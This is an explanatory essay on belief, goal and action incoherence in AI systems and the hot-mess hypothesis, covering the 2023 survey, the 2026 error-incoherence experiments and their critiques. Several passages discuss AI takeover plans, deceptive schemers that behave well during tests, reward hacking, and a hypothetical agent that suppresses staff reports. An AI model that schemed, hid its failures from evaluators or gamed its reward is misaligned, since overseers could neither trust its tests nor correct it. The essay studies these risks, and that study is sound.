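# Incoherent Beliefs, Incoherent Goals and Unstable Actions in AI Systems

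## What does it mean to call an AI system incoherent?

Writers on AI safety call a system coherent if its beliefs agree with one another, its preferences do too, and its actions follow steadily from both. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics. It matters in AI safety because of a long-standing worry that an AI system might seize power in pursuit of a goal its makers did not intend. This worry assumes coherence, since the system would have to keep to its goal through a long and difficult plan. A system too incoherent to do that might still cause accidents, even bad ones, without attempting a takeover.

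An AI system can be incoherent in different ways. *Belief incoherence* means that its beliefs cannot all be true, or its probabilities cannot all be correct. *Preference incoherence*, or goal incoherence, means that its rankings of outcomes conflict, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Action instability* means that a system with fixed beliefs and preferences still chooses differently from one try or step to the next, or fails to carry out what it chose. Each fault concerns a different part of standard decision theory, and each can occur without the others.

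### The parts of a decision

Expected-utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) divides it into a utility function, which gives each consequence a number for how much the decision-maker prefers it, a probability function, which gives each possible event a number between 0 and 1, and a rule that combines the two. The rule is to choose the act *a* with the highest value of

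EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *s* ranges over the states of the world, the things outside the agent's control that affect the result. P(s) is the probability of a state, and U(a, s) is the utility of the result if the agent does *a* in that state.

Suppose a purchasing agent, a program that orders stock for a warehouse, assigns a probability of 0.7 to a delivery arriving tomorrow as scheduled. It can wait, which is worth 100 if the delivery comes and 0 if it does not, or order a backup load from a more expensive supplier, which is worth 65 either way. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so the agent waits. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the backup were worth 75, the ranking of the three results would be the same, but the agent should order the backup instead of waiting. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected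 Utility*, the encyclopedia's companion entry, makes the same point with an example about a walker and an umbrella.

Utilities can also be derived from preferences. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences over gambles. If the preferences satisfy these conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.

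### "Belief" and "goal" in a language model

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue it piece by piece, or agents that developers build on top of them. Saying that such a system has beliefs and goals does not imply that it has convictions or desires as people do. Even for people, philosophers disagree about what a utility function is. Some hold that it corresponds to a real quantity such as strength of desire. Others, according to the encyclopedia's entry on rival theories, regard it as only a convenient way to represent preferences. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether probabilities measure partial belief or merely describe betting behaviour.

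We can use the words "belief" and "goal" without deciding whether AI models really have either. In this sense, a model's belief is the probability it gives, or the one its answers and bets imply. Its goal is the outcome its choices tend to promote across different situations.

However, the theorems that derive a utility function from preferences apply only to preferences that satisfy the conditions. An incoherent system violates them, so an observer cannot infer from its choices a single P and a single U on which it acts. The observer can only attribute to it individual probabilities for particular events and individual choices between particular options. To call the system incoherent is then to claim that no single P and U is consistent with all of these attributions.

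### Belief incoherence and the Dutch book

Suppose that the purchasing agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to "the delivery arrives" and 0.6 to "it does not". Perhaps it took one figure from the supplier's record and the other from the weather forecast and never compared them. This would be a small case of fragmentation, in which separate sets of beliefs guide different tasks without being checked against each other. A bet that returns 100 if the delivery arrives is worth 70 to the agent, and a bet that returns 100 if it does not is worth 60. The agent therefore considers those prices fair and buys both bets, for 130 in total. Exactly one bet pays, so the agent gets back 100 and loses 30 whether or not the delivery arrives.

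A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "incoherent" when they are open to a Dutch book and "coherent" otherwise. The underlying theorem is that for any betting prices that break the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, which is roughly that no such set exists when the prices obey the axioms.

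The Dutch book is better understood as a test for incoherence than as a measure of the harm incoherence causes, because the loss is sure only if somebody offers the bets and the agent takes them. The same entry notes that an incoherent agent may never meet a bookmaker who can exploit it, may refuse to bet, or may even profit, since the same prices guarantee a gain if the agent sells the bets instead of buying them. If the purchasing agent had sold both bets for 130, it would have been 30 richer.

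The fault can do harm even when no bookmaker exploits it. The backup load is worth 65 whatever happens, but with these two figures the formula scores it at 0.7 × 65 + 0.6 × 65 = 84.5. Waiting still scores 70, so the agent now orders the backup, although its utilities and decision rule have not changed.

### Preference incoherence and the money pump

Now suppose the agent's probabilities are sound, but its preferences among three suppliers' contracts form a cycle: it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. It holds X. A broker offers Z in exchange for X and a fee of 1, and the agent accepts because it prefers Z. The broker then offers Y for Z, and then X for Y, charging 1 each time, and the agent accepts both trades. The agent now holds X again but has paid 3 in fees, and the broker can repeat the same trades.

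This is a money pump. An agent with foresight can avoid the simple version, as Johan Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Money-Pump Arguments*. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backwards from the last. It would accept the final swap, so accepting the second would leave it with X after paying all three fees. It would rather keep Z, so it stops after one trade.

Gustafsson replies with a different sequence of offers. In warehouse terms, the broker first offers to let the agent pay 1 to keep X and end the dealing. If the agent refuses, the broker will offer Y, and if it refuses that too, Z. The agent foresees that it would take Z over X at the last stage, and so would take Y over Z at the second. The first stage is therefore a choice between paying 1 to keep X and ending up with Y, and the agent pays if its preference for X over Y is worth more than 1. Despite using foresight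 perfectly, it pays for something it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson is criticising the structure of the preferences, and he explicitly does not argue that cyclic preferences are likely to turn out badly in practice. Whether pressures of this kind would push a real AI system towards coherence is a separate question.

The purchasing agent's preferences also cannot be represented by a utility function over the contracts, because X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, so X would score above itself. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, draws this conclusion only for utility over final outcomes. The restriction matters because, if the agent may care about whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score to whatever the agent did. On that reading, the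 purchasing agent just likes swapping contracts. Gustafsson rules out this reading by treating two outcomes as different only where it would be rational to care about the difference. Anyone who claims that an AI system's preferences are cyclic therefore needs to say what the outcomes are and why the differences between one occasion and the next should not count.

### Action instability

In the last version of the example, the agent's probabilities are sound and its ranking has no cycle. It correctly calculates that waiting is better than ordering the backup, by 70 to 65, but it still orders the backup one time in ten.

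The agent's loss in this example is small, averaging half a unit per decision. Unlike in the cases above, a broker cannot arrange a sure loss, because nobody can say in advance which decision will go wrong. Repetition also helps here, though it would not correct probabilities that sum to 1.3 or remove a cycle of preferences. If the agent makes the choice three times independently and goes with the majority, it picks its best option 97.2% of the time.

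Action instability is variation in an agent's choices that remains when its beliefs and preferences stay fixed, which distinguishes it from preference incoherence. An agent might always order the backup when the form mentions "a 30% chance of shortage" and always wait when it mentions "a 70% chance of arrival". Its choices vary predictably because its ranking of the two options reverses with the wording, so this is a conflict of preferences rather than action instability.

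### What incoherence is not

A belief can be false without being incoherent. If the supplier went bankrupt last night and the agent still gives 0.95 to the delivery and 0.05 to its failure, the agent is badly wrong, but its beliefs are coherent because the two probabilities sum to 1. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates the difference with a program that stores the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries read 3, 5 and 11, an inspector can tell from those entries alone that something is wrong. To catch a false belief, the inspector has to check the world. Decision theory mostly doesn't address that task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality that sets aside whether beliefs are reasonable or desires appropriate, so even a monstrous goal can be coherent.

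An agent can also want several things and still be coherent. The purchasing agent may care about price, full shelves and fair wages at the supplier's plant, and one utility function can weigh all of these against each other. Its goals are incoherent only when its rankings of whole outcomes contradict each other.

Incomplete preferences are a harder case. The agent may have no view on whether a greener supplier is better or worse than a more reliable one. Gustafsson distinguishes this from indifference by asking what happens if one supplier offers a small discount. An indifferent agent would then prefer that supplier, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences would still have no preference. A gap violates completeness, so the agent does not maximise expected utility in the strict sense. Gustafsson thinks that gaps are also irrational, because the agent could swap the greener contract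 for the reliable one and then swap back to a slightly worse version of the first, without ever choosing something it ranks lower than the alternative. He grants, though, that the agent need not make the second swap. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility must follow strategies that are plainly worse than others available to them. On either view, an agent with incomplete preferences lacks a ranking rather than having two that conflict, so it seems best to leave incomplete preferences out of the definition of incoherence.

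An agent with a complicated goal can look incoherent from outside. An observer who does not know that the warehouse's contracts carry penalties at the end of each quarter may find the agent's orders erratic. The worry is greater for systems whose aims people understand poorly. It also applies to the evidence for the hot-mess hypothesis, whose author acknowledges that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people can make sense of fewer of their actions.

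Finally, some agents vary their behaviour on purpose. If a supplier sends short loads whenever it expects no inspection, the agent does best to inspect at random, since the supplier could learn any fixed pattern. Many games have random optimal strategies, and a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a LessWrong critique, objected that a definition based on variance would classify even perfect players of such games as incoherent. The random inspector does what it decided to do, unlike the agent that waits nine times in ten.

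### The hot-mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." He observed that humans, the most intelligent creatures, pursue inconsistent and shifting goals and undermine their own efforts. If AI systems follow the same pattern, making them more intelligent is unlikely to produce a superhuman machine that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal, and we should expect failures more like industrial accidents. He supported the idea with a small survey of expert judgements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues later tested it on AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by measuring what share of the models' errors comes from variation between repeated tries.

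Whether a less coherent AI system is less likely to take over depends on the kind of incoherence. Suppose the purchasing agent tried to gain control of the warehouse's bank accounts with a forty-step plan. If it had cyclic preferences among X, Y and Z, it might still carry out every step, because no step depends on those three contracts. If its probabilities about deliveries were inconsistent, it might do equally well unless the plan relied on a delivery. But if it took its own best option only nine times in ten, and could neither notice nor repair a mistake, it would complete all forty steps about once in seventy attempts.

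## What did the studies behind the hot-mess hypothesis measure?

The evidence for the hot-mess hypothesis comes mainly from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey and from experiments published in 2026 by Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein. Both studies use the word "incoherence", but the survey collected opinions about how well behaviour fits a goal, while the experiments measured how errors scatter. Neither study directly measured whether a system's beliefs conflict.

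### The 2023 survey

Fourteen people took part. All had a PhD or were working towards one, most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning, and Sohl-Dickstein knew all of them personally. Four of them each drew up a list: one of machine-learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people, and one of institutions such as companies and governments. The lists came to 60 entries. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and sorted by intelligence.)

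Sohl-Dickstein tried to keep his own view out of the results by not telling the raters his hypothesis and by shuffling the starting order for each of them. He also asked each rater about only one of the two qualities, so that none of them would think about how the two were related.

The coherence raters were asked one question in three ways: how well they could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to maximise a single fixed utility function, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided being a "hot mess" that undermines itself. For machine-learning models, they were to judge the trained model's behaviour on its tasks and ignore the training.

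The raters' rankings fitted the hypothesis. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the entries that one set of raters ranked as more intelligent tended to be those that the other set ranked as less coherent. However, raters ranked machine-learning models as far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive. Its main weakness is that the raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He reported that the trend was still larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages. But he also suspected that the raters had understood the question differently. If so, the averages mix rankings of different qualities, and small error bars do little to address that problem.

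A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that the question's first two phrasings suggest an entity that wants one fairly specific thing. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google, but Google may just be pursuing more goals, and more complicated ones, which is not incoherence. The third phrasing concerns an entity whose parts work against each other. The commenter's example is a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment without ever changing approach. Someone with elaborate but well-organised values could rate as incoherent under the first two phrasings and coherent under the third.

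Simple systems may also seem more coherent because people usually see them in settings where they work well. A thermostat on a living-room wall seems to keep the room at 20 degrees reliably, but with a lit candle under it, it would leave the heating off even if the room were freezing.

None of the three phrasings mentions beliefs. The first two are about preferences, and the third covers both incoherent preferences and unstable actions without separating them. Contradictory beliefs could affect a ranking only if they led to visibly self-defeating behaviour, so an entity that held such beliefs but steadily pursued one goal might have been ranked among the most coherent. The survey therefore offers no evidence that more intelligent entities have less consistent beliefs.

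### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein wanted objective measurements to replace these opinions, and a footnote to his 2023 essay already contained the idea for one. When a highly intelligent AI system does something people do not want, it may be reliably doing something else, or it may be behaving unpredictably. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Hägele and colleagues built their measure on this distinction:

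Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. The classical bias-variance formula compares models from repeated training runs, but Hägele's team applied it to repeated tries by a single trained model. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means that all of its error comes from variance.

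One way to calculate these quantities on multiple-choice questions uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives and the truth. Suppose the right answer is A, and the model answers A on half of its tries and B on the other half. We can write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1).

- A try that ends in A has an error of 0, and a try that ends in B has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. The average error is 1.
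- The average answer is (0.5, 0.5), so bias² is (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.5.
- Each individual answer is at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from the average answer, so the variance is 0.5.

The error-incoherence is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

This number doesn't show why the model switches, because three different causes could produce the same 0.5. Suppose the model is asked which of two suppliers, A or B, can deliver by Friday. It may have conflicting beliefs, with the suppliers' records pointing to A and the weather forecast to B, and small differences in the prompt may determine which of them it uses. It may have conflicting goals, so that it sometimes tries to be accurate and sometimes tries to agree with the customer's guess. Or there may be no conflict, only noise in how the model picks its words. A later proposal aims to explain more by splitting the measured incoherence into three failure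 modes.

A fourth possibility is that the model coherently gives each supplier a probability of 0.5 and picks a letter at random because it must answer with one. The team reduced this problem by asking the leading commercial models to give a probability for each answer. A model that replied (0.5, 0.5) on every try would have an error of 0.5, no variance, and an error-incoherence of 0, although it would be just as uncertain as the model that switches.

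The measure can also miss incoherence completely. The purchasing agent that gave a delivery a 0.7 probability of arriving and a 0.6 probability of not arriving had incoherent beliefs, but it reported the same two figures every time, so any resulting error is pure bias. The same is true of an agent with a fixed cycle of preferences that always makes the same trades. A conflict of beliefs or preferences counts as error-incoherence only if it makes the model's answers change from one try to the next.

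The paper's main results use a variant of the measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare probability distributions. This variant penalizes a confident wrong answer much more heavily than the Brier score does. The even split between A and B has an error-incoherence of 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.95 under this variant, with the small correction that the team added to avoid infinite values. An error-incoherence value therefore means little by itself. The team's conclusions are about trends, which they found to be similar under both variants.

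### The models and the tasks

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models in several sizes. These models are now more than a year old. All are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Two of the tests, GPQA and MMLU, were sets of multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. The third, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems in real software projects. The model works on them as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results, and the team scored each attempt by the share of automatic checks that the repaired code passed. The fourth, Model-Written Evals, includes questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The team compared the model's replies with the answers that the test's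 makers had labelled as safe.

The team collected at least 30 tries at every question. On GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and ran the model three times with each. The variance therefore comes partly from differences between runs with an identical prompt and partly from changing the examples, which should not affect the right answer. The measure adds these two sources together, even though an answer that reliably changes with the examples is closer to a conflict of beliefs or preferences than to action instability.

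### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

On every task, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. On multiple-choice questions, bias and variance both grew with the length of reasoning, but variance grew faster. In an extreme case that the team selected for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every try at a question about being disconnected.

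The team also removed the answer options from the Model-Written Evals and let the models reply freely. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the replies to each question were spread. With a few exceptions, the replies were more spread out when the models had reasoned longer. Because these questions have no right answer to compare the replies with, the test measures only variance and cannot show how much of the error comes from variance.

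Models may reason longer about harder questions, and one commenter on the LessWrong critique thought this made the finding trivial. The commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes and nothing suggests that they cause more misalignment, so the share of error due to mistakes must rise. But this argument treats all mistakes as variance, while the formula counts a mistake as bias if the model gives the same wrong answer on every try, so it wasn't clear in advance that harder questions would increase variance more than bias.

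Difficulty could still explain the difference between questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median amount of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions scored only slightly differently from those with fewer, but their errors were again much less consistent.

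This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may allow a short plausible argument for only one answer but long plausible arguments for several. The question itself would then make the answers from longer attempts more varied, whichever model was answering. Causation could also run the other way, if a model writes more when it has no strong lean toward one answer. The correlation seems solid, but the team did not investigate the mechanism behind it.

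By contrast, a larger reasoning budget, which companies let users set, made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The team suspects that a larger budget allows more backtracking and correction, but they could not see how the companies implement these budgets. They also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction. More frequent use was associated with higher error-incoherence on MMLU but had no clear relation to it on GPQA.

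Averaging worked much better. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change. For the model that splits evenly between A and B, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.5 to about 0.016 and the error-incoherence to 0.03. But the averaged answer would still be close to half A and half B. Averaging would stop whatever conflict produced the split from showing up as variation, but would not remove it. The team also notes that an agent acting in the world often cannot use this remedy, because it cannot undo an action and try again.

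### Larger models

The hot-mess hypothesis is about intelligence, so the results on model size bear on it most directly, and they are mixed. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the largest they used for this purpose, reasoned about them. Errors fell as the Qwen3 models grew. Bias declined at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance declined much more slowly on the questions that took the most reasoning. The larger models' errors were therefore more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest group. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

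In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the original paper's abstract emphasised the exceptions. By his reading, error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the fifth, and he thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. One of the original paper's authors replied that two of the three settings in their comparison showed a robust link between greater intelligence and less consistent errors. Those two were the 2023 survey and an experiment with very small purpose-built models. Results were mixed in the third, which tested actual language models. The same author went on to make a weaker claim, which is the defensible one, that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent.

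Some of the rise on hard questions may also be a product of the formula. Suppose again that a model always chooses either A or B, and A is right. If it chooses A on 10% of its tries, its error is 1.8, of which 0.18 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.1. If a larger model chooses A on half of its tries, the error falls to 1 and error-incoherence rises to 0.5. At 90%, the error is only 0.2 and error-incoherence is 0.9. With two possible answers, error-incoherence under the Brier score is always equal to the share of tries on which the model is right. A model can thus become "more incoherent" on a question simply by starting to get it right. (This cannot by itself explain the finding about reasoning length, because accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer.)

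RobertM made a related objection with a hypothetical model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model hardly ever fails, but it counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. He asked why this should reassure anyone that the model would not coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. One of the paper's authors answered that such a model would be in a better position than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would tend to differ between copies of the model and over time. He added that this could still go wrong.

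The answer is fair, but it covers only the model's failures. According to the revised account, the measure is separate from how often a model errs and how consistent it is when it succeeds. If an agent made a random mistake on one step in a thousand, all of its errors might be variance, yet it would still complete a forty-step plan 96% of the time.

### The trained optimiser

To study goal pursuit more directly, the team trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. The team generated 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps towards the bottom and wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. They then trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step. The largest is thousands of times smaller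 than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. They started each model from 4,096 different points and ran it on its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

Larger models ended closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The team concluded that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. If this were true of AI systems in general, we could expect capable models to pursue roughly the right objective but fail in unpredictable ways, as the hot-mess hypothesis predicts.

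In this experiment, "variance" means the scatter of end points across different starting points, which is not quite what it means in the other experiments. The team had each model always choose its most probable next digit, so a model would follow exactly the same path each time it started from the same point. The variance therefore shows that a model's reliability depended on where it began, but it does not measure how much the model's behavior would vary between runs from the same starting point.

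RobertM criticised the interpretation of the bias, because a small model that ends up far from the bottom of the bowl is unable to get there, and nothing suggests that it is aiming for somewhere else. He distinguished bias that comes from a lack of ability from bias that comes from a lack of propensity, and argued that only the second resembles a misaligned goal. The author who replied did not follow the distinction, since inability can itself produce a tendency to behave in a certain way. I think the distinction matters, because more training on the same examples would remove the first kind of bias but might only strengthen the second. A commenter who defended the paper thought the experiment was at least some evidence that models learn the right target first, but did not say how much. I think it is only slight evidence, because every path in the training data led to the same kind of destination,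 so the models had no rival goal to learn.

### Errors in the training objective

The paper also divides bias itself into two parts:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

The first part is the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded. ("Mesa" comes from "mesa-optimiser", a name for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.) The second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted.

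Suppose the warehouse's owners want full shelves, but in training they reward the purchasing agent for a low number of reported shortages. The agent learns to reject the staff's reports. This is exactly what its training rewarded, so the first part of the bias is zero and the second is large. The agent will behave this way consistently, and making it more capable will only make it better at suppressing reports.

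Hägele and colleagues believed that their own tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer and a software check either passes or fails. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence about how large the gap is elsewhere. They worried that if an objective was badly specified, this gap would become the main source of error as models grew more capable, because the other sources would shrink towards zero. They therefore recommend more research on goal misspecification and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. This concern is also a large qualification to the hot-mess hypothesis, because by their account a very capable system with a flawed training objective would fail coherently.

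### Schemers and deliberate randomness

RobertM also complained that the paper practically assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning AI systems that behave well while people are testing them so that they can pursue a different goal later. A co-author replied that schemers clearly fit the framework because they consistently bring about an outcome that people do not want, which makes their failures bias.

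This is right about a schemer's behaviour as a whole, but the team could measure only behaviour on tests. A schemer that answered science questions honestly would show little bias on them, and its remaining errors might be as scattered as any other model's. RobertM wrote that such systems would "look 'incoherent' but friendly while you're measuring them". Sohl-Dickstein had described the same problem in 2023, writing that a highly coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered.

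Another commenter offered a more careful argument for the paper's relevance. Many people who expect an AI takeover think that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goals will. Such a model would competently pursue an unintended goal, so its failures should look consistent. The commenter's example was an agent that was meant to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. If advanced models' failures are mostly inconsistent, they are probably not failing in this way. I think the argument works in principle, and it explains why an observer might care about the ratio of variance to error. But the commenter described the evidence so far as extremely weak, and it is weakest for schemers, which have a reason to hide their consistent failures during tests.

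The measure would count a perfect player who randomises in a game as incoherent. This objection doesn't affect the study's results, because every scored question had a correct or preferred answer. A model had nothing to gain from varying its reply, so the variance on those questions was a real fault. The objection does apply if the measure is extended to negotiation, security or creative work, where varied behaviour can be the best policy. Hägele and colleagues say that the method needs well-defined targets and that this limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

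### What the authors conceded and what they still defend

One of the paper's authors agreed with part of RobertM's critique. He thought the team had caused much of the confusion by using the word "coherence", and he suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team had not studied how few errors a model makes. They also had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are related to each other, which would matter a great deal for a long plan. He also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

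The team then revised the paper and its accompanying blog post. In the abstract submitted to the ICLR conference, Hägele and colleagues had written that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the revised paper, they wrote that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". In the blog post, they changed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" and added a point about the limits of their method. Another author apologised for the post, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the paper.

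Hägele and colleagues kept their forecast in both versions of the abstract, which suggest that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. They support this with a theoretical argument as well as their data. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each step it takes depends on the state it has reached, and that very few dynamical systems behave like optimisers of a fixed goal. Developers would therefore have to work hard to build one that did. RobertM found this argument empty, because very few dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. The author who replied accepted the comparison and said that this was the point, since almost every useful property takes hard work to instil. There is a separate dispute about whether laboratories are already doing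 that work for coherence.

The same author defended the extrapolation to superintelligence by pointing to scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models' errors fall as the models grow. These patterns have often held from toy systems to the largest models, and he trusts them more than thought experiments. But scaling laws are useful for prediction because the same quantity keeps moving in the same direction, and error-incoherence rose with size in some of these experiments and fell in others. The forecast also extrapolates from the consistency of wrong answers on tests to the consistency of an AI system's goals. A system could have high error-incoherence and still keep one goal throughout, as the purchasing agent did when it ordered the wrong load one time in ten.

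## Can behaviour show which kind of incoherence a system has?

Choices alone cannot show which kind of incoherence a system has. When the purchasing agent orders a backup load it does not need, the cause may be a wrong probability, an odd preference or a slip, and watching a thousand more orders may not reveal which. Experiments help, but each relies on an assumption about what the experimenter has left unchanged.

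### One set of choices, many beliefs and goals

The formula for expected utility uses probabilities only to multiply utilities. Suppose the agent gives the delivery a 0.8 chance of arriving. It values an extra crate of stock at 10 if the delivery arrives and at 40 if it fails, because the shelves will then be nearly empty. A voucher for a crate that is valid only if the delivery arrives is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the agent, and one valid only if the delivery fails is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8. Another agent gives each event a probability of 0.5 and values a crate at 16 either way, so each voucher is also worth 8 to it. As long as further crates are worth as much as the first, the two agents will make the same choice between any two bundles of vouchers.

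In general, an observer can replace the probabilities P(s) with any nonzero probabilities Q(s) and multiply every utility in state s by P(s)/Q(s). Every expected utility stays the same, so the choices also stay the same.

Suppose a differently worded form leads the first agent to treat the "delivery fails" voucher as worth twice the other one. Its probability that the delivery fails may have risen from 0.2 to one third, or it may now value a crate on empty shelves at 80 instead of 40. In the first case its beliefs conflict between the two forms, and in the second its preferences do. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices, so those choices can't show which kind of incoherence the agent has.

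Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, which lets them infer probabilities from bets. The assumption is plausible for people betting small sums of money, but it is unclear what the equivalent prize would be for a language model.

Researchers can also ask the model for its probabilities, but then they need to know whether to trust the answer. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that needs no assumption about the model's utilities. If the reported probability contains all the information the model used in its decision, then among patients it gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses with the disease should be no more likely to have it than those it does not. The model should also choose actions that suit illness more often as its reported probability rises.

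The team asked GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first check. Knowing the model's decision improved predictions of the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the others, so the stronger models' reports left out relatively little. Only one combination clearly failed the second check. Models that did well on these checks did not necessarily give mutually consistent probabilities, so a model's decisions can match its stated beliefs even when those beliefs are incoherent.

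According to Yamin and colleagues, passing both checks would show only that some roughly rational decision-maker with the reported beliefs could have behaved the same way. A sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a more general result. The paper is about inferring what people want, but its argument applies to any agent. It divides the agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's reasoning, including its biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π, which is what the agent does in every situation, and has to work out p and R.

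The observer cannot do so, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. Three pairs that fit the purchasing agent's orders equally well show how far apart the explanations can be:

- The planner produces these orders regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero for everything. The agent has habits but no goals.
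- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else. The agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The agent is perfectly irrational and hates everything it does.

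Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these three absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. They prove that the three are among the simplest pairs available in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any sensible pair also produces another pair of about the same length that fits the same behaviour. An agent that competently serves the warehouse therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to ruin it but always chooses the worst action for that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

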